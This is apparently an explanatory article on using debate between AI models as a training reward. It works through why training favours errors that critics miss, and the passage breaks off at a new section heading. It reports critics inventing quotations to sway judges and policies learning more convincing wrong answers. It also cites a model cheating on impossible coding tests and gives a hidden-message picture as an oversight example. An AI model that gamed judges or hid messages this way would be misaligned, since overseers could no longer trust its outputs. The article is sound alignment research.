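# Policies that learn answers whose flaws AI debaters fail to expose

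## How can a debate between AIs supply the reward for training a policy?

Debate is a proposed method for training AI models on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. One model gives an answer, a second model argues that it is wrong, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides whether the answer stands. The verdict is then used as the reward for training the answering model. This training reinforces answers the judge accepts, which include correct answers but can also include wrong answers with an unexposed flaw, meaning an error that the debate fails to make the judge recognise.

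The policy is the model being trained. It could write many different answers to any question, some more probable than others. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, some procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score is called the reward, and it is the only information the algorithm has about how good an answer is. If the procedure gives a wrong answer a high score, training therefore makes that answer more probable, just as it would a correct one.

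In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the policy's output, for example by comparing a final answer in mathematics with a known solution or by running code against tests. Where no such check exists, a language model can act as judge, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the field, treats the AI's judgement as a substitute for a human's and examines how closely the two match and how the AI's bias affects later learning. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post on the Google DeepMind paper of the same title, nearly all tasks have some element that no program can score, and a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far too many for a human to judge quickly.

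### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of using debate here, and it begins with tasks of increasing difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and a model can learn those by imitation. Other tasks are beyond the person's own skill, but the person can recognize success, as when a robot does a backflip. On harder tasks, the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one because the flaw is too subtle to spot unaided. A second model could point out the flaw, but its objection might be mistaken, so the first model needs a chance to reply. The exchange continues until it reaches something the person can settle.

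"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska", and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had forgotten about passports would have felt sure of Bali after the first two statements, and one who had never heard of the expedited service would have felt sure of Alaska after the third. The debate skips almost everything else that matters to the choice, such as beaches and the weather in February, because each debater's best strategy is to argue the one point most likely to win.

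In the formal version, both debaters see the question and state an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements until a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and the debaters learn by self-play, as programs for Go and chess had done. Irving and colleagues suggest giving both debaters the same weights, since a debater much stronger than its opponent might lie in ways the opponent cannot refute. Sharing weights does not remove the advantage of speaking first or last.

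This method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, the best strategy for both debaters should be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and self-play should move them towards that strategy. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical claim that has to be settled separately for each setting.

Complexity theory shows what an opponent could add in an idealised setting. Let H be a judge that runs a quick computation and returns 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A model without a critic wins on question q by finding any statement x such that H(q, x) = 1. With a critic in the game, the model needs an x that holds up against every possible reply y:

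∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another quantifier. Judging lone answers can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. Debates whose length can grow polynomially with the question can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that theorists believe is much larger and that contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number. No judge could recount them, but Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too. Bob names a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and this continues until the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test.

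That result assumes perfect play. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that theorists have mostly analysed games in which the debaters already know the judge, and have largely ignored learning. Training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. The 2018 paper offered little evidence on this because the language models of the day were too weak to debate, according to Quanta Magazine. Its one experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two players took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier, which named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% when an honest player and a liar chose the six. A search algorithm picked the moves, so neither player was trained.

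Judges in more recent experiments have read real arguments, with mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar technologies before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. People who had a single one-sided adviser instead did not improve. Among weaker language models serving as judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

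Some of that variation may depend on what the critic knows and how the judge uses it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Debate improved the verdicts in three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of merely summarising them. Five pairings is a small sample, but the condition makes sense, because a judge has little to gain from a critic that knows no more than it does. Neither team trained its debaters to win, so these figures describe the quality of the reward at the start of training, before any model has adapted to the judge.

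### One training step

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model this way on competition-style mathematics. Their game is lopsided where the 2018 game was symmetrical. A proposer gives the only answer under debate, and a critic attacks it. A step runs roughly like this:

1. The policy, prompted as proposer, reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
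2. The same model, under a different prompt, acts as critic. It sees the problem and the visible solution, and writes a short critique. A word limit applies, between 50 and 150 words depending on the run.
3. The judge, a smaller model whose weights never change, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently. Suppose six votes accept the answer and two reject it. The solution then earns 6/8 = 0.75 and the critique earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.
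4. The algorithm uses these debate rewards to update the weights that both roles share.

A score of 0.75 is good or bad only relative to the alternatives. For each problem, the algorithm picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. The update rule is proprietary, but a common choice is to compare each score with the average of its group. Suppose four solutions to one problem earn 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The average is 0.5, so the update makes the top solution more probable and the bottom one less probable, and the middle two have no effect.

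Debate training doesn't use the correct answer to the problem. Kenton and colleagues had reference answers, which they used as ground truth to measure how the debate runs were going. For comparison, they also trained one policy by plain RLAIF, with the same judge but no critic, and another by RLVR, where the reward comes directly from the reference answers.

The critic's incentives also differ from those in the 2018 game, where nobody had to argue for a falsehood. The critic is rewarded only for votes to reject, so it has to mislead the judge to get any reward when the solution is right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton openly accept this. They want the strongest possible attack on every solution and do not much mind if the critic lies, as long as the proposer's answers are right.

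Their reason is that the critic has no role after training. At deployment they keep only the proposer's first response, and Irving and colleagues likewise observed that at test time the game can stop once the debaters have stated their answers. The trained policy therefore takes no more compute to run than any other. However, users receive the answer without a critique, so if the judge regularly missed a kind of flaw in training, there is no further debate to catch it.

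### Is the policy one of the debaters?

Debaters can also supply the reward from outside, by labelling the answers of a policy that never debates. Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, did this for research ideas. Their policy, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, proposes an idea for solving a research problem. Three agents built on a larger model, two analysts and an evaluator, then discuss whether the idea matches the abstract of a real paper on that problem, and the evaluator awards 1 or 0. (Having the real abstract to hand is a luxury that most proposed uses of debate would lack.)

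In a labelling arrangement like this, the algorithm updates only the policy, so the debaters keep misjudging the same kinds of answers, and the policy can drift towards those answers throughout training. Salimi and colleagues found such gaps in their earlier judges. At one stage the policy produced ideas containing a placeholder, "... the answer part ...", and the judge filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that it matched the abstract, and awarded a 1. The researchers had to fix the judges by hand and tried more than fifty prompting strategies. Their final panel accepted no wrong ideas in a set of 177 examples, which were drawn from several training runs and labelled by seven experts. This is a good result for existing outputs, but it leaves open how the panel would perform on outputs from a policy trained against it.

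When the policy is the proposer and shares weights with the critic, as in the DeepMind runs, the critic changes along with the answers. If an update makes the model better at finding a certain mistake, the critic can use that improvement at the next step. But the critic may not keep pace, and Kenton and colleagues warn that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning when they share weights. The judge stays fixed. A developer can also make the policy the proposer and leave the critic untrained, so that the policy again trains against a fixed critic and judge. Researchers disagree about how much it helps to train the critic alongside the policy.

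### Measuring the policy and the judge separately

Lechner and colleagues' notation shows why one score is not enough. In round t, the proposer puts forward a label ŷₜ, the judge gives a verdict ỹₜ after the debate, and the true label is yₜ. Over T rounds, the proposer's loss is the number of rounds in which ỹₜ ≠ ŷₜ, and the critic's loss is T minus that number. The quantity that matters is the number of mistakes, which counts the rounds in which ŷₜ ≠ yₜ. If both debaters know the judge and play perfectly, the proposer's loss and the number of mistakes are both zero. During learning the two can differ, and the debaters observe only the verdicts.

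Proposer accuracy is the share of the policy's answers that are correct by ground truth. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with ground truth. A judge makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong answer and a false rejection when it fails a correct one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training signal, treats proposer accuracy as the measure that ultimately matters, because the aim is to produce a good policy and the judge is only there to help train it.

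The two accuracies can move in opposite directions. The invented figures below group 100 answers by whether they are correct and whether the judge accepts them, early and late in training. By the late stage, the critic has learned to persuade the judge to reject many more correct answers but has become no better at getting wrong ones rejected.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | 40 early, 35 late | 10 early, 35 late (false rejections) |
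| **Answer is wrong** | 10 early, 6 late (false acceptances) | 40 early, 24 late |

Judge accuracy falls from 80% to 59% during training, while proposer accuracy rises from 50% to 70%. The average reward for an answer drops from 0.50 to 0.41, so someone watching only the reward would conclude that the policy was getting worse. The policy can still improve because, late in training, a correct answer passes half the time and a wrong one only a fifth of the time, so correct answers still earn more reward on average. Arcadia Alignment makes the general point that a judge only needs to be informative on average, much as an imperfect reward model can still improve a policy.

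This affects how to read the experiments. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task, and Kenton and colleagues define it as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient over training. The coefficient is calculated from all four cells of the table and equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the invented example it drops from 0.60 to 0.28, which counts as reward hacking by that definition even though the critic is fooling the judge and the policy's answers are improving.

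False acceptances are more worrying than false rejections for the policy itself. Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances teach a policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false rejections only withhold reward from good answers. This slightly understates the harm of false rejections, since an algorithm that compares scores within a group will make a wrongly rejected answer less probable. But only a false acceptance rewards an error that the policy can then repeat. If the judge's false acceptances cluster on one kind of wrong answer, that kind can earn full reward every time while the judge's average performance still looks respectable.

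## Why would training favour errors that the debaters miss?

If a judge accepts one kind of wrong answer slightly more often than correct answers, training will push the policy towards that kind of answer. A standard result in reinforcement learning can be used to estimate roughly how far.

### The selection formula

Developers rarely let a policy chase reward without restraint. They usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. The algorithm then looks for the policy π that maximises

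average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the policy before training, and the positive number β sets the size of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two policies are. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new policy produces, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the new and old policies produce y. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and large when the new one often produces answers that the old one rarely produced.

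The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

new share ∝ old share × exp(reward/β)

An answer's share is how often the policy gives that answer to a particular question, and exp(x) is e raised to the power x. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling so that the shares add up to 100%.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help. The value of a little extra probability on an answer y with reward r(y) is r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1), so this must be the same for every answer. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives the formula. The result is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution,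 control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Harder optimisation here means a smaller β, which reduces the penalty for moving away from the old policy, so differences in reward have more effect on the new one. At β = 1, training multiplies the probability of an answer with reward 1, relative to an answer with reward 0, by about 2.7. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

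In debate training, an answer's average reward is the rate at which the judge accepts it, so the algorithm treats a wrong answer the same as a correct one if the judge accepts both equally often.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before training, 50% of the policy's answers to a question are correct, 45% have errors the critic exposes, and 5% have errors it misses (hidden errors). The judge accepts only 80% of the correct answers because the critic sometimes persuades it to reject them. It accepts 10% of the answers with exposed errors and 95% of those with hidden errors. The critic and the judge don't change during training.

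At β = 0.1, the correct answers get a weight of 50 × e⁸, or about 149,000. The exposed errors get 45 × e¹, about 122, and the hidden errors get 5 × e⁹·⁵, about 66,800. Dividing each weight by the total gives the shares in the table, which also lists them for other values of β.

| | Correct | Wrong, exposed | Wrong, unexposed | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.49 |
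| β = 0.23 | 81% | 3% | 16% | 0.80 |
| β = 0.1 | 69% | 0.1% | 31% | 0.85 |
| β = 0.05 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0.90 |

Light optimisation removes most of the exposed errors, raising accuracy to a peak of 81% when β is about 0.23. As β falls further, few exposed errors are left to remove, and hidden errors replace correct answers. At β = 0.05 the policy is less accurate than it was before training. The mean reward rises throughout, so a developer without ground truth would think the policy was steadily improving.

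This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Before training, the judge's acceptance is decent evidence that an answer is right, since 81% of accepted answers are correct. At β = 0.05, only 30% are. The judge and critic treat each kind of answer as they did before, but they now see a very different mix of answers.

### What decides whether hidden errors spread

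Dividing the formula for hidden errors by the formula for correct answers gives

new ratio of hidden to correct = old ratio × exp((r_hidden − r_correct)/β)

where r_hidden and r_correct are the two acceptance rates. In the example they differ by 0.15. The ratio starts at 1 to 10, and training multiplies it by about 4.5 at β = 0.1 and by about 20 at β = 0.05.

Suppose the judge accepts both correct answers and hidden errors at a rate of 0.90. The exponent is zero, so the ratio of hidden errors to correct answers stays at 1 to 10 however hard the algorithm optimises. The exposed errors disappear, and the policy ends up about 91% correct and 9% wrong. Hidden errors make up a larger share of the total than before only because the exposed errors are gone, and the share of correct answers grows by the same factor. If a slightly better critic lowers the acceptance rate for hidden errors to 0.70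 while the judge accepts correct answers at 0.80, training reduces the hidden errors, and harder optimisation removes more of them.

Training favours hidden errors when they score higher than correct answers, so the false acceptance rate alone can't show whether it will. If a judge passes 70% of hidden errors but 80% of correct answers, training will still discourage the errors. A stricter judge that passes only 30% of hidden errors will favour them if it passes 25% of correct answers.

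Even when hidden errors and correct answers earn equal reward, training can leave a policy giving mostly hidden errors on hard questions, which are the questions debate is meant for. The formula applies to each question separately, and on a hard one the policy may seldom find the correct answer. Suppose 0.1% of its attempts are correct and 5% contain a hidden error, and the judge accepts both with probability 0.90 and everything else with probability 0.10. Hidden errors outnumber correct answers 50 to 1, and training preserves that ratio because the rewards are equal. At β = 0.1, training removes nearly all the exposed errors, and about 97% of the policy's answers are then wrong in a way the debate doesn't reveal.

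The example assumes that all answers of one kind have the same acceptance rate, but in practice rates will vary among both correct and wrong answers. The probability of the most accepted answers in each group grows fastest. At a small enough β, the outcome depends on whether the answer with the highest acceptance rate is correct, so training could favour wrong answers even if correct ones have a higher average rate.

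The fixed ratio in the equal case is also a property of the ideal optimum, which real training may not reach. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes a policy to concentrate on a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only resists this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when β is small and the network can't represent the ideal mixture, training tends towards a policy that gives nearly the same high-scoring output every time. In a debate with equal acceptance rates, that output could be a correct answer or a hidden error, because the reward favours neither, though the starting shares favour the correct answer.

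### Why might a correct answer score lower than a hidden error?

The critic's reward gives it a reason to invent flaws in correct answers, although one would expect the need to invent them to give correct answers an advantage. In the mathematics runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics learned to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles occasionally won some of the judge's eight votes, but rarely a majority. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, critics bluffed by making up quotations or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and this easily swayed the judge.

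Attacks like these can lower the score of any answer, including one with a hidden error. They favour hidden errors only if they lower the scores of correct answers more, which there is some reason to expect. Hidden errors are by definition the wrong answers that get past the judge, so they all score well, while some correct answers are clumsy, terse or hard to follow. Kenton and colleagues' judge was often persuaded when the critic pointed out a step that the proposer really had skipped, and a correct solution can skip steps too. A correct solution to a hard problem may also depend on an unfamiliar argument that a weaker judge distrusts, whereas a wrong solution can use whatever argument looks most natural.

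None of this proves that the difference usually favours hidden errors. It probably varies between kinds of question, and even within a training run, since a critic that learns during training will change the acceptance rates.

### No intent to deceive is needed

The formula has no term for what the policy believes or wants. Some of the policy's answers contain honest mistakes that happen to get past the critic and the judge, and training reinforces those answers. The policy does not need to know that an answer is wrong, or know anything about the judge. Training selects for these mistakes, much as an antibiotic can select for resistant bacteria without any bacterium having planned it. Because the policy has no plan to deceive, a developer who looks for signs of one in its private reasoning may find nothing.

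Training can only reinforce answers that the policy already produces, and it may never sample one that turns up once in ten million attempts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates how often training would reward phrases that can fool a language-model judge, such as a fake verdict planted in the answer. If the policy produces such a phrase in about 4% of its responses and the judge accepts it about 10% of the time, the training setup yields about one rewarded response per step, or about 300 over 300 steps. At that scale, a policy had exploited a judge engineered to be exploitable. The researchers didn't think a training run was worth doing against a judge for which the figure stayed below 0.17 per step. Errors that debaters miss should spread in the same way, starting with mistakes that the policy already makes fairly often.

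Repeated training favours hidden errors more strongly. Developers sometimes train in rounds and measure the KL penalty in each round from the latest policy instead of the original one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this kind have the same theoretical optimum as one round with β divided by k. In the invented example, two rounds at β = 0.1 would therefore take accuracy from 50% to 69% and then down to 33%. Even if hidden errors have an advantage of only 0.02, one round at β = 0.1 multiplies their ratio to correct answers by 1.2, and twenty rounds multiply it by 55. Real training may do less harm than the formula predicts. In the paper's experiments, training in rounds reached a significantly higher true reward than lowering β, although the formula gives both the same optimum.

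Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to human reviewers in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe could fail even if the agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to reviewers, so the mistakes that survive will concentrate among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Continued training could make these mistakes increasingly hard to spot.

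The worked example shows the same concentration. Hidden errors make up 10% of wrong answers before training and more than 99% after training at β = 0.1. This also happens in the equal case, where accuracy rises to 91%. Bowkis and colleagues' point is about which mistakes remain, so it can hold even for a policy that makes far fewer mistakes than before training. A reviewer who checks a sample of answers and finds nothing wrong therefore learns less after training than before.

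Their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiment to test it. They list failures of current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Experiments with reward models and human judges provide better evidence that training can make errors harder to spot.

### Evidence from outside debate

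Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of optimising a model against an imperfect reward. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model is trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer and then scores the policy's answers. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human labellers and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy models to predict which answers the large model would score higher, and then optimised policies against the proxies.

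The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n, an alternative to training that draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its gold score followed the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants, so it peaks at d = a/(2b). They fitted the curve with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and it didn't raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. This suggests that a larger β limits the damage from a bad reward only by reducing optimisation.

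Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to optimisation producing answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. On such answers, the features the proxy rewards no longer track quality. If a proxy has learned that longer answers tend to be better, for example, the policy may keep making its answers longer after this has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to manipulate the proxy deliberately, because the models of 2022 were too weak. If the proxy differed from the gold reward only by well-behaved random noise, some of the optimisation would be wasted on answers that scored well by luck, but the gold score would keep rising. In debate training, averaging the judge's votes reduces random noise but leaves consistent mistakes in place, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

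In later work, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy reward and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks making the policy worse. The formula fitted their experiments closely, including some in which they reweighted 8,192 sampled answers per prompt by exp(reward/β), as in the selection formula. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. A debate judge is usually a prompted model with no such training set, so these numbers don't apply to it. But a reward containing limited information about correctness can probably still support only a limited amount of optimisation.

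These experiments used models in place of people, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then asked 35 people with reading experience and 10 students with programming experience to check the outputs, allowing three minutes for a question and ten for a program. After training, people approved of the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but correctness barely improved.

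Wen and colleagues found that wrong answers became more convincing after training. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted the wrong answer more often afterwards. For the story questions, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model trained specifically for them, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general-purpose one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. On the story questions, the trained models fabricated more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the checkers wrote. The flawed reward seems to have been responsible, because models misled people far less when the researchers rewarded true correctness instead.

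Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the story results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code truncated the stories so heavily that the policy lacked the information it needed for about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model was never given the story. When they reran the version that used the general-purpose reward model, with full stories and a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of reward hacking. With the newer model and truncated stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments, but they noted that the programming setup also truncated about a third of its prompts.

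Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they question how much this happens in a normal training setup. Their result fits the selection formula rather well. A reward model without access to the story has to give a correct answer and an equally eloquent wrong one the same score, so training can select only for eloquence. With access to the story, it can score correct answers higher, and training then favours them. The false acceptance figures from Wen and colleagues are therefore best read as what happens when the reward contains very little information about correctness, and they are a poor guide to RLHF in general.

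More recent experiments with AI judges have produced similar failures. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a score with judges that don't. Policies trained against the reasoning judges got high scores from a stronger "gold-standard" judge, but they did so by learning to write adversarial outputs. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that uses a language model as the judge.

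*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a policy against a judge that had no reference answers, then checked the policy's answers against ground truth that the judge never saw. The policy became no more correct, but its errors became more convincing. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all of them agreed, still passed 55% of the wrong answers that had fooled the original judge. Training directly against the panel didn't help either. The policy had evidently found errors that several quite different models tend to miss, and a critic in a debate would have to detect such errors before it could point them out to the judge.

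## Which flaws can survive a debate?

A debate exposes a flaw only if the question covers the flaw, the critic finds it and demonstrates it, and the judge accepts the demonstration. If any of these steps fails, a wrong answer can earn as much reward as a correct one. It matters which step failed, because a better critic won't help if the judge ignores critics.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
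| The critic does not find the flaw | A picture contains a secret message that only its author knows how to read |
| The critic suspects a flaw but cannot demonstrate it | A critic calls a program's search method unreliable, but the program gives the right answer on every input the critic tries |
| The critic demonstrates the flaw but the judge is not moved | A critic raises two false alarms before reaching the real error, and by then the judge distrusts it |
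| The question does not cover the flaw | A program has a security hole, but the judge only has to decide whether it passes its tests |

### The critic does not find the flaw

A critic as capable as the policy may still miss the policy's errors, because the policy knows how it produced its answer and the critic may not. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 debate proposal, wrote about this as the informed oversight problem. *Informed oversight*, a 2016 article by Jessica Taylor on the explanatory website Arbital, gives four examples. In each, an agent A produces an output y, and an overseer B gives it a reward B(y) that should track its true value U(y). This works if A can't predict B's mistakes. However, A may have thoughts while choosing y that B never has, so A can sometimes predict B's mistakes even if B is smarter.

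Suppose A must fill in part of a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, using numbers that belong to at least one of them. A solves the whole puzzle and hands over a few rows. B can solve the puzzle too, but it will probably reach a different solution, which doesn't show whether A's rows can be completed. A can resolve this by handing over the rest of the grid, which B can check in seconds. If B rewards only complete grids, A will always supply one when its answer is good.

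Suppose A's task is to produce a picture of a cat with no hidden message in it. A could hide a message by slightly changing the colours of pixels. B can't detect this, so B has to give every cat picture the same score. If A hid a message, it could prove this by explaining how to read it, but it would lose reward by doing so. A can't prove that a picture has no message, because showing that one way of decoding it gives gibberish doesn't rule out all the others.

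The other two examples use a one-way function O, such as SHA-256, which is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. In the first, y is good if it equals O(111x) for some string x. B can't tell this from y alone, but A can reveal x, which B can check with a single computation. In the second, the rule is reversed, and y is good if it doesn't equal O(111x) for any short x. The intended strategy is to pick y at random. A dishonest author instead picks a short x and submits O(111x), which looks as random as an honest answer. If x is 80 bits long, a critic would have about 10²⁴ possibilities to try, although anyone who knew x could prove the flaw to a judge by revealing it.

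A comment below the article points out that with the Sudoku and the first rule for the one-way function, the answer's author can justify a good answer, so B can easily reward it for the justification. With the picture and the reversed rule, a short proof can show that an answer is bad but not that it is good, and the author has every reason to withhold a proof that its own answer is bad. One of Christiano's proposals was to base the author's reward on how informative its explanation is as well as on the overseer's evaluation. William Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses the difficulty that arises when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. The comment also points out that an author who chooses the answer may choose one because there is a lot to say about it.

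Debate rewards a critic for giving arguments against an answer, but the critic still has to find them. Sharing weights with the proposer doesn't give the critic the information it lacks. Kenton and colleagues, for example, hid the proposer's private reasoning from the critic. Taylor considers letting the overseer see the proposer's thoughts, but notes that the overseer would then have to understand how the proposer thinks. Current models write much of their reasoning in ordinary language, so this should be easier than it looked in 2016, provided the written reasoning includes whatever mattered to the answer.

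In all four examples, the author knows whether its answer is good. When a policy makes an honest mistake, there may be nobody who knows the answer is wrong. If the policy has learned a wrong date, a critic with the same weights will probably have learned the same wrong date and find nothing to attack.

### Do critics from the same model family share blind spots?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. The models solved problems and judged solutions from themselves, other models in their family and models from other families. They were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and their own family. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, though slightly less likely to accept them from others. Even between families, a model accepted more wrong answers from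 models whose solutions resembled its own. Checking helped less on factual recall than on mathematics and logic, which makes sense, because checking a remembered fact takes the same knowledge as stating it.

Those models had no reason to attack the solutions. A debate critic does, so it will usually object to something, but it may not pick the real error. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to testing whether critics find real errors, because it asked reviewers to list specific ones. They reviewed 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the errors, while two by Opus 4.6 caught 42.7%.

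The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than from using a critic from another family. A cheaper model from another developer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model. The mixed pair still missed over 40% of the errors.

Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar, and that language-model judges favour models similar to themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, according to Song, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

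*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. This is weak evidence of shared blind spots. Two perfect forecasters with the same information would give the same probabilities, so they would make identical errors whenever an event surprised them. Their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though neither had overlooked anything.

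Some evidence points the other way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had leading models check AI agents' work against lists of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On coding tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements.

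*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that whether models' errors overlap a lot depends on what one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. Suppose overlap means the errors two models share, divided by all the errors that either makes. Two independent models that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%, and two that are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by about 18%. So an overlap of 16% could mean that models share many blind spots or none, depending on how often they are wrong.

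Sampling more critics from one model probably adds little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an error correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model. By the usual formula, ten forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent ones. This is a forecasting result too, so it may overstate the problem for critics that look for errors in a written argument.

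Critics from the policy's own family probably share some of its blind spots, and a capable critic from another family should find some errors they miss. It won't find all of them; the mixed panel of judges in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* missed some. The debate experiments don't settle how much changing the critic's family would help, because Kenton and colleagues used Gemini models in every role, and Elasky and colleagues always paired a debater with a judge from the same developer.

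### The critic suspects a flaw but cannot demonstrate it

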